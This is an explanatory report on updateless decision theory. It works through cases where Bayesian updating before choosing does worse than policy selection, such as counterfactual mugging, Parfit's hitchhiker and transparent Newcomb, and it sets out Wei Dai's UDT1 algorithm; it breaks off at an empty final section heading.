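# Decision algorithms for problems where Bayesian updating gives the wrong choice, and updateless decision theory

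## Why do agents update their beliefs before they choose?

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) uses the beliefs it started with to work out which plan of action does best on average, then keeps to that plan whatever it later learns. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, introduced the idea in August 2009 on the online reasoning forum LessWrong, in a post titled "Towards a New Decision Theory" (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*). Dai and others were responding to a small class of problems in which the usual way of choosing (the agent learns what it can, then takes the act that looks best) does worse on average than a plan the agent could have made beforehand.

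Updating before choosing works very well outside the class of problems this report covers. Understanding why helps explain its failures within that class.

Decision theorists describe an agent by how probable it thinks each state of the world is and how much it values each outcome. As the philosopher Michael Titelbaum explains, a statement of subjective probability expresses the speaker's degree of confidence in a proposition. The values are numbers called utilities. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats preferring the option with the highest expected utility as the orthodox norm.

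### An example with a medical test

For example, a patient who may have a disease puts the probability of illness at 10% before any test. This is the prior, the probability an agent assigns before it observes anything in the problem. A test comes back positive for 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. The treatment has side effects, so the utilities are 100 for being healthy and untreated, 90 for healthy and treated, 70 for ill and treated, and 0 for ill and untreated.

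With no test available, treatment has an expected utility of 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 90 = 88 and no treatment has an expected utility of 90, so the patient should decline treatment.

Suppose the patient takes the test and it comes back positive. Of 1,000 patients who take the test, 100 are ill and 90 of those test positive, while 900 are healthy and 180 of those test positive. So 90 of the 270 positive results belong to ill people, and the probability of illness conditional on a positive result is one third. Bayesian updating, also called conditionalization, means replacing the prior 10% with that one third. An act's expected utility after this step is called its posterior value. Treatment has a posterior value of 83.3 and no treatment has 66.7, so the patient should accept treatment. After a negative result the probability of illness falls to 1.4%, and declining treatment has the higher posterior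 value, 98.6 compared with 89.7.

The agent multiplies its prior by the likelihood of the data, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and then maximises expected utility. The LessWrong note *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* calls this procedure "naive decision theory".

The patient could also have decided before the test what to do for each result. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two results and two acts, there are four policies. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected utility calculated with the prior. The table splits each policy's value into the part from positive results and the part from negative results. The entry 22.5, for instance, is 0.09 × 70 + 0.18 × 90.

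| Policy | Part from positive results | Part from negative results | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 18.0 | 72.0 | 90.0 |
| Always treat | 22.5 | 65.5 | 88.0 |
| Treat only after a positive result | 22.5 | 72.0 | 94.5 |
| Treat only after a negative result | 18.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

The best policy is to treat only after a positive result, and the patient who updates does this without drawing up the table. The test raises the best available score from 90 to 94.5, so it is worth 4.5 points. Free information of this kind can never have negative value, because the patient can always choose a policy that ignores it.

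### Why the two methods agree

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Write *o* for an observation and π for a policy, so that π(*o*) is the act the policy assigns to *o*. The ex ante value of π is a sum over all states of the world: each state's prior probability times the utility that the policy yields in that state. Now assume that this utility depends only on the state and on the act the agent takes after the observation it actually makes there, and that the choice of policy does not change how probable the states are. Group the states by the observation the agent makes in them, take P(*o*) out of each group as a common factor, and the sum becomes:

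V(π) = Σ P(*o*) × EU(π(*o*) | *o*), summed over every observation *o*

Here EU(*a* | *o*) is the posterior value of act *a*. Each act appears in exactly one term, so changing the act after a positive result doesn't affect the negative term, as the table shows. P(*o*) is a positive constant, so it doesn't change which act is best. The agent can therefore find the best policy by maximising each term separately.

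Updating is also practical because it leaves an agent fewer options to compare. With 20 possible observations and two acts, there are over a million policies, but an agent that waits for its observation compares only two acts.

Updating before choosing relies on separability, the assumption that what an agent gets after one observation does not depend on what it would have done after another. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on aligning AI, similarly distinguishes normal problems, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's behaviour after the input it actually received, from problems in which its behaviour after any possible input may count. According to the entry, choosing by policy and choosing after updating yield identical policies in normal problems.

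The assumption fails if the medical case changes slightly. Suppose an insurer can predict what the patient would do after a positive result. If the insurer predicts treatment, it imposes a surcharge worth 10 points of utility, but only if the patient tests negative. The expected utility of treating only after a positive result then falls by 0.73 × 10 = 7.3 points to 87.2, below the 90 for never treating. Yet a patient who has tested positive still does better with treatment, by 83.3 to 66.7, because the surcharge doesn't apply after a positive result. A patient who updates will therefore accept treatment after a positive result, and the insurer, predicting this, will impose the surcharge whenever the test is negative. On average, the patient who updates ends up 2.8 points behind one who would have refused.

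### Causal and evidential decision theory

Calculating posterior value involves a further choice when an act is evidence about something it does not affect. This does not happen in the medical case, where deciding to take the treatment neither causes the disease nor is evidence about whether the patient has it. But if a gene causes both heart disease and a craving for coffee, and coffee itself does not harm the heart, then drinking coffee is evidence that the drinker has the gene.

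An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for. The agent calculates expected utility using probabilities conditional on performing the act, so the bad news counts against drinking the coffee. (Whether it still counts once the drinker has noticed the craving is an old dispute about EDT.) An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the act causes. It holds fixed the probabilities of everything the act cannot influence, including the gene, so it drinks the coffee. The theories differ on how an act bears on the world, but in the standard forms of both, the agent updates on its observations before choosing, so the trouble with the insurer arises for both.

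### The Dutch book argument for updating

So far, the case for updating is that it leads to the right choices. There are also arguments that a rational agent must update this way, and that the patient's confidence should go to one third rather than, say, a half.

Bayes' theorem alone does not settle what the patient should believe after the test. It relates probabilities that the patient holds before the test, so somebody could accept the arithmetic and still believe something else afterwards. The LessWrong post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* makes a similar distinction. It places the familiar arguments that an agent's degrees of confidence should obey the probability axioms under the "statics" of belief. How those degrees should change over time needs a separate argument.

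The best-known one concerns betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent considers individually fair but that together lose the agent money whatever happens. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookmaker offers some of the bets before the agent learns something and some after. Suppose a bookmaker knows that our patient plans to move to 50% after a positive result. The bookmaker proceeds as follows.

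1. Before the test, the patient sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $600 if the patient is ill. The price is $200, which the patient must refund if the test is negative. At a conditional probability of one third, that is fair.
2. Also before the test, the patient pays $27 for a ticket worth $100 if the result is positive. The probability of a positive result is 27%, so that is fair too.
3. If the result is positive, the patient, now 50% confident of being ill, pays $300 for a ticket worth $600 in case of illness.

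After a positive result, the two $600 tickets cancel, and the patient is left with 200 − 27 + 100 − 300 = −$27. After a negative result, the patient returns the $200 and again loses $27. If the patient had planned to end up below one third, the bookmaker would have swapped the buying and selling of the $600 tickets. The patient can avoid a guaranteed loss only by planning to move to exactly one third.

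A second argument for conditionalization is that it maximizes expected accuracy, meaning that no other rule brings the agent's later beliefs closer to the truth on average, as calculated from the agent's prior probabilities.

The Dutch book is a weak argument against updateless choice, though, because an agent that never updated and compared policies by ex ante value would also escape it. The agent would value the policy "buy the last ticket if the result is positive" at 0.09 × 600 − 0.27 × 300 = −$27 and turn the ticket down. The patient loses money by valuing a bet one way when planning and another way when the time comes. The tickets are also separable, since each pays according to the illness and the test result, not what the patient would have done in some other case.

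### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

The exploited patient lacks dynamic consistency, which means later carrying out the plan one judged best at the start. Dynamic inconsistency is common outside decision theorists' puzzles. For example, an agent that discounts the future hyperbolically may prefer the larger and later of two rewards while both are far off, then take the smaller one when it comes near. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that exponential discounting prevents this, but that inconsistency can arise for other reasons.

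Economists closely link dynamic consistency with updating. Siniscalchi (2011) observes that Bayesian updating ensures dynamic consistency, provided the agent's attitude to risk stays the same. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency "the primary justification for Bayesian updating". They also say that dynamic consistency is implicit in the common economic practice of modelling a multi-stage problem as a single choice of a binding plan at the start.

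But updating does not guarantee consistency everywhere. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the property for plans: if it would be rational to choose a plan outright, then it is rational to do what the plan prescribes at each point. Schwarz finds that an attractive form of CDT violates this property in a variant of a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The case starts from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice.

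Dynamic consistency is usually paired with consequentialism. Galanis (2021) discusses them as the two most widely used constraints on how preferences change as information arrives. Consequentialism, which here is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name, means that present preferences do not depend on branches that did not come about. An agent that satisfies it is indifferent between two plans that prescribe the same thing in every case still open, however much they differ in the cases it has ruled out.

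In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it had probabilities and utilities and maximised expected utility. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, extended this kind of result to an agent that also has preferences after learning something. From axioms about preferences, including dynamic consistency and consequentialism, Ghirardato derived the agent's probabilities, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian updating.

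Given expected utility, consequentialism and dynamic consistency together lead to updating, as the table above illustrates. By consequentialism, only the positive column matters to which act the patient should prefer after a positive result. We can therefore fill in the negative column however we like, as long as we do it the same way for both acts, which gives two complete policies. By dynamic consistency, the patient's preference between the acts after the result must match the ex ante preference between these policies. The policies differ only in the positive column, where the values are 22.5 and 18. Dividing both by 0.27, the probability of a positive result, gives the posterior values, 83.3 and 66.7.

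### What Wei Dai took from the theorem

On 16 November 2009, three months after introducing UDT, Dai wrote about Ghirardato's paper in the post *Why (and why not) Bayesian Updating?*. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai stressed that the axioms are necessary and sufficient for representing an agent as one that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. Because the axioms are necessary, updating is no longer the right description of how an agent should choose if it has good reason to violate even one of them.

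Dai argued that some problems violate an assumption behind Bayesian updating. One example is the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell two identical junctions apart. Another is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks an agent for money if a coin lands one way. If the coin lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money when asked. Dai took these problems as a reason to look for an alternative to Bayesian updating, such as UDT.

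In counterfactual mugging, an agent that judges paying to be the best plan must violate either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. If it pays, it follows its plan, but it does so because of what would have happened in a branch it now knows to be unreal, which consequentialism forbids. If it refuses, it respects consequentialism but abandons its plan. The theorem doesn't favour either choice. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni would give up dynamic consistency, because a person at different times is, in his view, no more a single decision-maker than several people are.

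Dai observes in a postscript that an agent in Ghirardato's theory could skip the rescaling, work with joint probabilities, and still act the same way. After a positive result, our patient would then give illness a weight of 0.09 and health a weight of 0.18, and would compare 22.5 with 18 instead of 83.3 with 66.7. Joint probabilities can never rise as evidence comes in, so the weight on illness falls from 0.10 to 0.09 even though the result should alarm the patient. Dai asked why human beliefs do not work like this. Updating affects choice only by removing the cases the agent has ruled out. In the insurer example, those cases are the negative results, which are where the surcharge falls.

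## In which problems does updating before choosing lose?

The best-known problem with a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A visibly holds $1,000 and box B is closed. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B only if it expected the agent to leave box A behind. EDT recommends taking only box B, because doing so is evidence that it is full. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside.

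This is not a failure of updating, because the agent observes nothing before it chooses. The two theories disagree about whether the agent should treat its choice as bearing on the contents of the box. Updating matters when the agent learns something before choosing and the predictor has responded to what the agent would do on learning it.

### Counterfactual mugging

The simplest such case comes from Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on heads. The predictor is honest and the agent knows the rules. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the money. (Nesov's post has the sides of the coin the other way round.)

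The agent has one decision to make, so there are two policies. Here dollars stand in for utility and the predictor is never wrong.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950. After the agent sees heads and updates, tails has probability zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. An agent using either CDT or EDT then refuses, because paying after heads neither causes it to receive $10,000 nor is evidence that it will. The predictor foresees this refusal, so an agent that updates gets nothing on tails either.

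Nesov sets up the problem to rule out the easy reasons for paying. An agent that knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay, but this agent hears of the game only after the toss. The offer is unique, so the agent gains nothing from a reputation for paying. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the agent can't reason that the reward goes to a real counterpart elsewhere. The only benefit of paying is in the branch that didn't happen. Whether paying is rational at that point is disputed, but the expected value calculated before the toss is not.

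The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, whichever policy the agent has. Then the ex ante values are:

Pay: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × *r* × 10,000 = 5,000*r* − 50

Refuse: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 − *r*) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000*r*

Paying is better when 10,000*r* > 5,050, or *r* > 0.505. If the predictor is right 90% of the time (*r* = 0.9), paying has an expected value of $4,450 and refusing has one of $500. The threshold is so low because the reward is a hundred times the payment. For a payment *c* and a reward *R*, the threshold is ½ + *c*/(2*R*). *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) gives a version where the agent pays $1 for a chance at $10, so paying is better there when the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

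The sum depends more on which predictors the agent expects to meet. One reader of Nesov's post proposed "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Nesov's predictor otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Refusing is worth more once *p* passes about 0.33. The $4,950 figure assumes that the agent will meet Nesov's predictor, so an agent with a different prior might do better to refuse.

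Nesov proposed the case, but the idea behind it is older. Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with two simulations of the agent, and argues that the agent should forgo the $1,000 even when the large box is empty. As in Nesov's case, the agent gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger one that it would have received had a random event turned out differently, and Drescher argues that it should keep using the original probabilities. Drescher says Nesov's version is simpler, since it needs only one simulation and the agent is told directly how the coin landed.

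Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, had come up with a similar case, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described in 2007. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives a gold coin only to someone who would have given a beggar a penny.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is less contrived than counterfactual mugging because the predictor is just a selfish driver who is good at reading faces. The driver finds the agent dying of thirst in the desert and offers a lift into town if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and pay it to the driver. The agent is also selfish, and nobody will enforce the deal.

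Suppose the agent values its life at $1,000,000. Once in town, it has $1,000,000 if it refuses to pay and $999,000 if it pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent refuses because, as the entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains, it can already see that it is in town, so paying would give it no further evidence that it has been rescued. Either agent knows in the desert that it will refuse, and the driver sees this in its face and leaves it there with $0. An agent with a policy of paying ends up with $999,000.

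If the driver reads faces correctly with probability *r*, paying is worth 999,000*r* and refusing is worth 1,000,000 × (1 − *r*), so paying is better once *r* exceeds about 0.50025, which is only slightly better than chance.

Newcomb's problem takes the same form if box B is transparent as well. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in B if it expects that the agent would take only B if it saw B full. An agent that sees both sums can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only B, so updating favours taking both, whether the agent follows CDT or EDT. But an agent with that policy will normally find B empty and get $1,000, while one that would take only B when it is full will normally find it full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent always takes both boxes when B is empty, the expected payoff is $11,000 for the first policy and $990,010 for the second.

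The predictor's rule has to refer to what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that a predictor can't always follow the rule of filling B exactly when it predicts that the agent will end up taking one box. If an agent takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty, the predictor breaks this rule whether or not it fills B.

Casper describes the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker as isomorphic, and the payoffs support this. Adding $1,000 to each of the hitchhiker's three outcomes ($1,000,000, $999,000 and $0) gives the three outcomes with the boxes. Both problems therefore have the same threshold, 0.50025.

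### Blackmail

In the cases so far, the better policy is to hand over money or decline to take it, but in counterfactual blackmail, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), it is to refuse to pay. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the researcher deploys the virus, the agent has a day to stop it by wiring $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and deploys the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

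After the demand arrives, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. The policy of paying therefore has an ex ante value of −$100 million. An agent whose policy is to refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing.

Perfect prediction matters more here than in the other cases, because an agent that refuses loses heavily if the researcher wrongly predicts that it will pay. Suppose the researcher deploys the virus whenever they predict payment, and the prediction is right with probability *r*. Paying costs 100*r* million on average, and refusing costs 150 × (1 − *r*) million. Refusing is better only if *r* exceeds 0.6.

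Soares and Fallenstein also describe evidential blackmail, a case in which EDT loses but CDT does not. The agent puts the chance of a scandal at one of its companies at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, then sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. On reading the letter, an EDT agent treats paying as proof that there is no scandal, and pays. This policy costs $100.2 million on average, nearly all of it paid to the researcher when there is no scandal, while refusing costs $0.6 million. A CDT agent also updates on the letter but refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal, so updating loses here only when combined with EDT's way of judging acts.

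### Where separability fails

The table sets out the four cases in which updating loses under both CDT and EDT, with a perfect predictor.

| Problem | What the agent sees | Values after updating | Ex ante values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin has landed heads | Refuse $0, pay −$100 | Refuse $0, pay $4,950 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | It is in town | Refuse $1,000,000, pay $999,000 | Refuse $0, pay $999,000 |
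| Transparent boxes | Box B is full | Take both $1,001,000, take B $1,000,000 | Take both $1,000, take B $1,000,000 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | The virus is in place | Pay −$100m, refuse −$150m | Pay −$100m, refuse $0 |

The patient in the medical example could choose the best act for each test result separately, because each act appeared in only one term of the ex ante sum and the probabilities of the results stayed fixed.

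In counterfactual mugging, the probabilities of heads and tails stay fixed at one half each, but the agent's act after heads also determines what it receives on tails. An agent that updates on heads maximises its payoff on heads and ignores how its act affects its payoff on tails.

With the hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and the blackmail, the act changes the probability of the observation itself. A hitchhiker who would pay reaches town with probability 1, and one who would refuse reaches it with probability 0. Posterior value measures how well the agent does in town, given that it is there, and so leaves out the effect of the policy on whether it gets there. This too breaks separability, since what the agent would do in town determines whether it dies in the desert. (Cases in which the agent has copies or forgets things cause trouble by a different route.)

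Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy can never do worse than updating first. An agent that compares policies can always select the one an updating agent would follow, and can sometimes select a better one. But the comparison has to let the prediction of the agent's behaviour vary with its policy. They show this with retro blackmail, in which the researcher makes that prediction using a copy of the agent's original source code. An agent that compares policies but counts only what its own choice causes will still pay, because it treats the copy's behaviour as fixed. If it expects the copy to give in, it would even spend $49 million to avoid a modification that made it refuse, since it expects to face the demand either way and paying is $50 million cheaper than refusing. So an agent that chooses without updating also needs an account of how its choice is related to predictions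 of it.

### Why an updateful agent would pay to stay ignorant

The patient gained 4.5 points from a free test. More generally, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalization never expects to lose by making a free observation before it acts. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. If a government wants to maximise total income, choosing the best tax scheme for each state can't do worse than imposing one scheme on the whole country. Similarly, an agent that looks can choose the best act for each possible observation, whereas one that doesn't look must choose a single act for all of them.

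Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging hears of the game before the coin toss. It can either give a binding answer at once or wait and answer after learning how the coin landed. If it answers at once, it agrees to pay, which has an expected value of $4,950. If it waits, it will refuse to pay on heads, and the predictor, foreseeing this, will give it nothing on tails, so waiting is worth $0. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $4,950 to answer before it learns the result, even though learning the result is free.

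Good's formula gives a different answer. An agent that plans to pay expects the predictor to forecast payment. With that forecast, the formula gives looking first a value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,000 = $5,000, because the agent would keep its $100 on heads and still collect on tails. But an agent that looked first would refuse to pay on heads, so the predictor would not forecast payment.

The theorem assumes, as Ahmed and Salow state explicitly, that making the observation does not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. That assumption fails here because success depends on the forecast, and the forecast depends on whether the agent will look before it answers. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this condition act-state independence and credits Seidenfeld (2009) with identifying its failure as a separate reason the theorem can fail. The theorem also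 requires dynamic consistency. If the agent kept to its plan after seeing heads, looking would not leave it worse off.

The same thing happens in the other cases. The agent facing counterfactual blackmail would pay up to $100 million for a filter that deletes the researcher's message unread, as long as the researcher knows about the filter before deciding whether to deploy the virus. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent may look inside box B before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. Wolfgang Schwarz observes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that an EDT agent should decline by its own theory. An EDT agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, so with a 99% predictor it expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, and it would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed. A CDT agent offered the look after the predictor has filled the boxes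 has no such reason to decline, since it takes both boxes either way. But Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) notes in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that under either theory it can be wrong for an agent to take free evidence when learning is itself a sign of how the world is.

An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid the coin, the message or the open box, because seeing them doesn't change what it does. Information can sometimes have negative value even under functional decision theory, although Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed the theory, list a non-negative value for information among its advantages. In another of Schwarz's counterexamples, a predictor puts $2 in a white box if it expects the agent not to look out of the window, and only $1 in a black box if it expects the agent to look. The amount depends on whether the predictor expects the agent to look, regardless of what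 the agent would do with what it sees, so even an agent that never updates should not look.

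## How does Wei Dai's first algorithm choose without updating?

An agent that chooses without updating has to count the effects of its act in every branch, including branches it has ruled out. It also has to let predictions of its behaviour vary with its choice, as retro blackmail showed. Dai's algorithm of August 2009, now known as UDT1, does both by treating the agent's decision as the output of a computation and considering what would follow from each possible output.

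In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program called S. S takes an input X, a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and outputs a decision Y. Saying "run S" doesn't answer what the agent should do, because the question is what S should be.

### What follows from an output

Suppose S returns Y on input X instead of some alternative Z. Every program that calls S as a subroutine with input X then receives Y, which may change the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. A program might instead contain a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. The choice of Y also determines what that subroutine returns, and Dai calls effects of this broader kind logical consequences. They can also arise when the other subroutine matches S only on some inputs,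 or returns only the first bit of S's output.

If a predictor runs a copy of S, or reaches the same answer by some shortcut, its forecast depends logically on what S returns. The agent doesn't cause the forecast, which may be years old, but if S returns "refuse", a perfect predictor can't have forecast that the agent would pay.

Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. In the medical example, the world program would determine whether the patient is ill, generate a test result, call S with that result as input, and compute the patient's health from S's output. An agent rarely knows which program its world is, so S includes a list of candidates, P1, P2 and so on, and preferences about how each one runs.

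UDT1 matches neither CDT nor EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs S, or something equivalent to it, when it fills box B, so UDT1 takes only that box, as EDT does. But the world program doesn't run S to determine who has the gene for heart disease and coffee cravings, so UDT1 drinks the coffee, as CDT does. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* argues for the second choice using the example of a brain lesion that makes people smoke. To cause the agent's choice, the lesion would have to have written part of the agent's source code, but UDT assumes that the agent controls that code. One reader replied that reframing the problem to get the right answer seemed like cheating.

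### The rule

For each possible output Y, the algorithm calculates

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

and returns the output with the highest result, which Dai calls Y*. The symbols are as follows.

- E1 is a possible execution history of program P1, meaning a full record of how it runs. E2 is the same for P2, and so on.
- ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ is a combination with one history for each program. The sum runs over all such combinations.
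- P_Y is the probability of a combination on the supposition that S returns Y on input X. (Despite the letter, it is not one of the programs.)
- U is the utility the agent assigns to a combination.

The probabilities P_Y come from a component that Dai calls the mathematical intuition. Once the output of S is settled, a fully specified program can run in only one way, so an agent with unlimited reasoning power would need no probabilities here. A real agent can't trace every program to its end, so it may be unsure, for instance, what a complicated piece of predicting software will return. The choice enters the formula only through the subscript Y, so considering a different output changes the probabilities of the possible histories but not the list of histories or their utilities.

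In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister restates the algorithm more formally. The mathematical intuition becomes a function M(X, Y, E), where X is an input, Y is an output and E is a combination of histories. For each X and Y, the values of M must sum to one over all E. Specifying a UDT1 agent requires its possible inputs and outputs, U, M, and the possible histories of each program.

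No prior over worlds appears in that list, because the prior is inside U. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U takes the form

U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …

where u1 is the utility of how P1 runs and the weight w1 is the prior probability that P1 is the real world. The input X doesn't appear anywhere in U, so nothing the agent observes can change the weights. This is what makes the algorithm updateless. (Whether such weights are better seen as beliefs or as preferences is a separate dispute.)

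### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's first example writes counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the result of the coin toss as its argument.

1. Set the agent's balance to $100.
2. If the coin is heads, run S on the input "heads". If it returns "give $100", subtract $100 from the balance.
3. If the coin is tails, run the predictor's software on S and the input "heads". If the software forecasts "give $100", add $10,000 to the balance.

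Running this once with heads and once with tails gives two world programs, each with weight one half. Utility is again measured in dollars, and the predictor is perfect.

| Output of S on "heads" | Final balance on heads | Final balance on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent pays after seeing heads. The starting balance adds $100 to both rows, so the two averages still differ by $4,950, the ex ante value of paying that we found earlier.

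Dai doesn't write out the predictor's software. The agent has to examine it and judge how closely its forecast tracks what S returns. Suppose the agent's mathematical intuition assigns a forecast of payment probability *a* if S pays and *b* if S refuses. Paying costs $100 in one program and brings an expected gain of (*a* − *b*) × $10,000 in the other. The two programs have equal weight, so the agent pays if *a* − *b* is more than 0.01. For a predictor that is right with probability *r* either way, *a* − *b* is 2*r* − 1, so the agent pays if *r* is more than 0.505, the same threshold as before. If the agent concluded that the forecast didn't depend on S, *a* and *b* would be equal and it would keep its money.

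### An urn where the best outputs match Bayesian predictions

Dai's second example, adapted from a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows that the same rule behaves like Bayesian updating where updating is right. An urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent sees them drawn one at a time without replacement, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. A prediction of 0.5 scores −1, and certainty in the right colour scores 0. Each of the 10! possible drawing orders has its own world program, and all the programs have equal weight. The input to S is the list of colours drawn so far.

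With no balls drawn, the best output is 0.5. Now suppose the first ball is red. There are 90 equally likely ways to draw the first two balls in order. In 20 of them both are red, in 25 a red is followed by a white, in 25 a white is followed by a red, and in 20 both are white. Only the first 45 call S with the input "red". If S returns *p* on that input, the part of the average score that depends on *p* is

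(20/90) × log *p* + (25/90) × log(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* = 20/45 = 4/9. Bayesian updating gives the same answer, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. The same reasoning applies at every later draw, so the best output is always the share of red balls among those left.

In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red and the next two white, and the outputs begin 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429. After the fifth red ball is drawn, the score is −7.98, and it stays there because the agent is then certain the remaining balls are white. An agent that predicts this way gets the same total in every order. There are 252 equally likely sequences of colours, and the probabilities it gives to the colours drawn in any sequence multiply to 1/252, whose base-2 logarithm is −7.98. An agent that always output 0.5 would score −10.

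Dai suggests that S could either deduce these outputs or approximate them by generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one with the best average score.

### Why dropping a program is not the same as updating

In the urn calculation, the 45 cases that start with a white ball don't affect the choice of *p*. A Bayesian would set their probability to zero and double the probabilities of the other cases so that they sum to one, but UDT1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The cases that start with white add the same amount to the score whatever S returns on "red", so they cancel when the agent compares outputs. As in the medical example, rescaling the remaining weights wouldn't change which option is best.

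Dai gives two conditions for ignoring a program in this way. The program must never call S with input X, and its run must be logically independent of what S returns on X. In the urn, the orders that start with white meet both conditions. In counterfactual mugging, the tails program meets only the first. The agent never sees heads in that program, but the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent would do if it saw heads. For the same reason, the negative test results must stay in the comparison when there is an insurer's surcharge.

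Bayesian updating applies only the first condition. It removes every world inconsistent with the observation, without checking whether anything in that world depends on the choice.

The cancelling also relies on U being a weighted sum. Dai allows U to be any function of the whole combination of histories, so even a program the agent can't affect might matter. For example, an agent that wanted at least one world to turn out well, no matter which, would need to know how the unaffected worlds turned out to decide how much to risk in the others.

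### What the agent believes about the coin

An agent that pays after seeing heads may seem to doubt what it saw. Dai accepted something like this in the discussion below *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, a post from September 2009. Dai thought that the agent doesn't update when told how the coin landed, so it still thinks both outcomes are possible. Steve Rayhawk, commenting on the original post, went further and thought that the agent would have no posterior probability for heads at all, only a measure of how much its decision could affect.

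But the agent can tell how the coin landed, since the word "heads" is in its input. Suppose the predictor, before asking for the money, asks the agent how probable it is that the coin landed heads, and scores the answer as in the urn example. The agent hears this question only if the coin landed heads, and its reply affects nothing if it landed tails, so its best answer is 1. It then hands over $100 because the tails branch still has a weight of one half in its calculation.

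The two numbers differ because one is for answering a question about the coin and the other is for deciding about the payment. An answer about the coin earns its score only in programs where the agent gives it, so the tails program cancels out and the result matches the Bayesian posterior. The payment changes the balance in both programs, and each program counts at its original weight. Where separability holds, the agent can use a single number for both purposes.

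One reader of the September post objected to the second number, saying they cared only about the world they were actually in and so "may as well have updated". Dai replied that someone who expected offers like Nesov's would want their future self to care about the other worlds too, because that would leave them better off now. Dai conceded that people might find this way of thinking too alien to adopt even if they wanted to, and thought it suited AI better.

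### Where the idea came from

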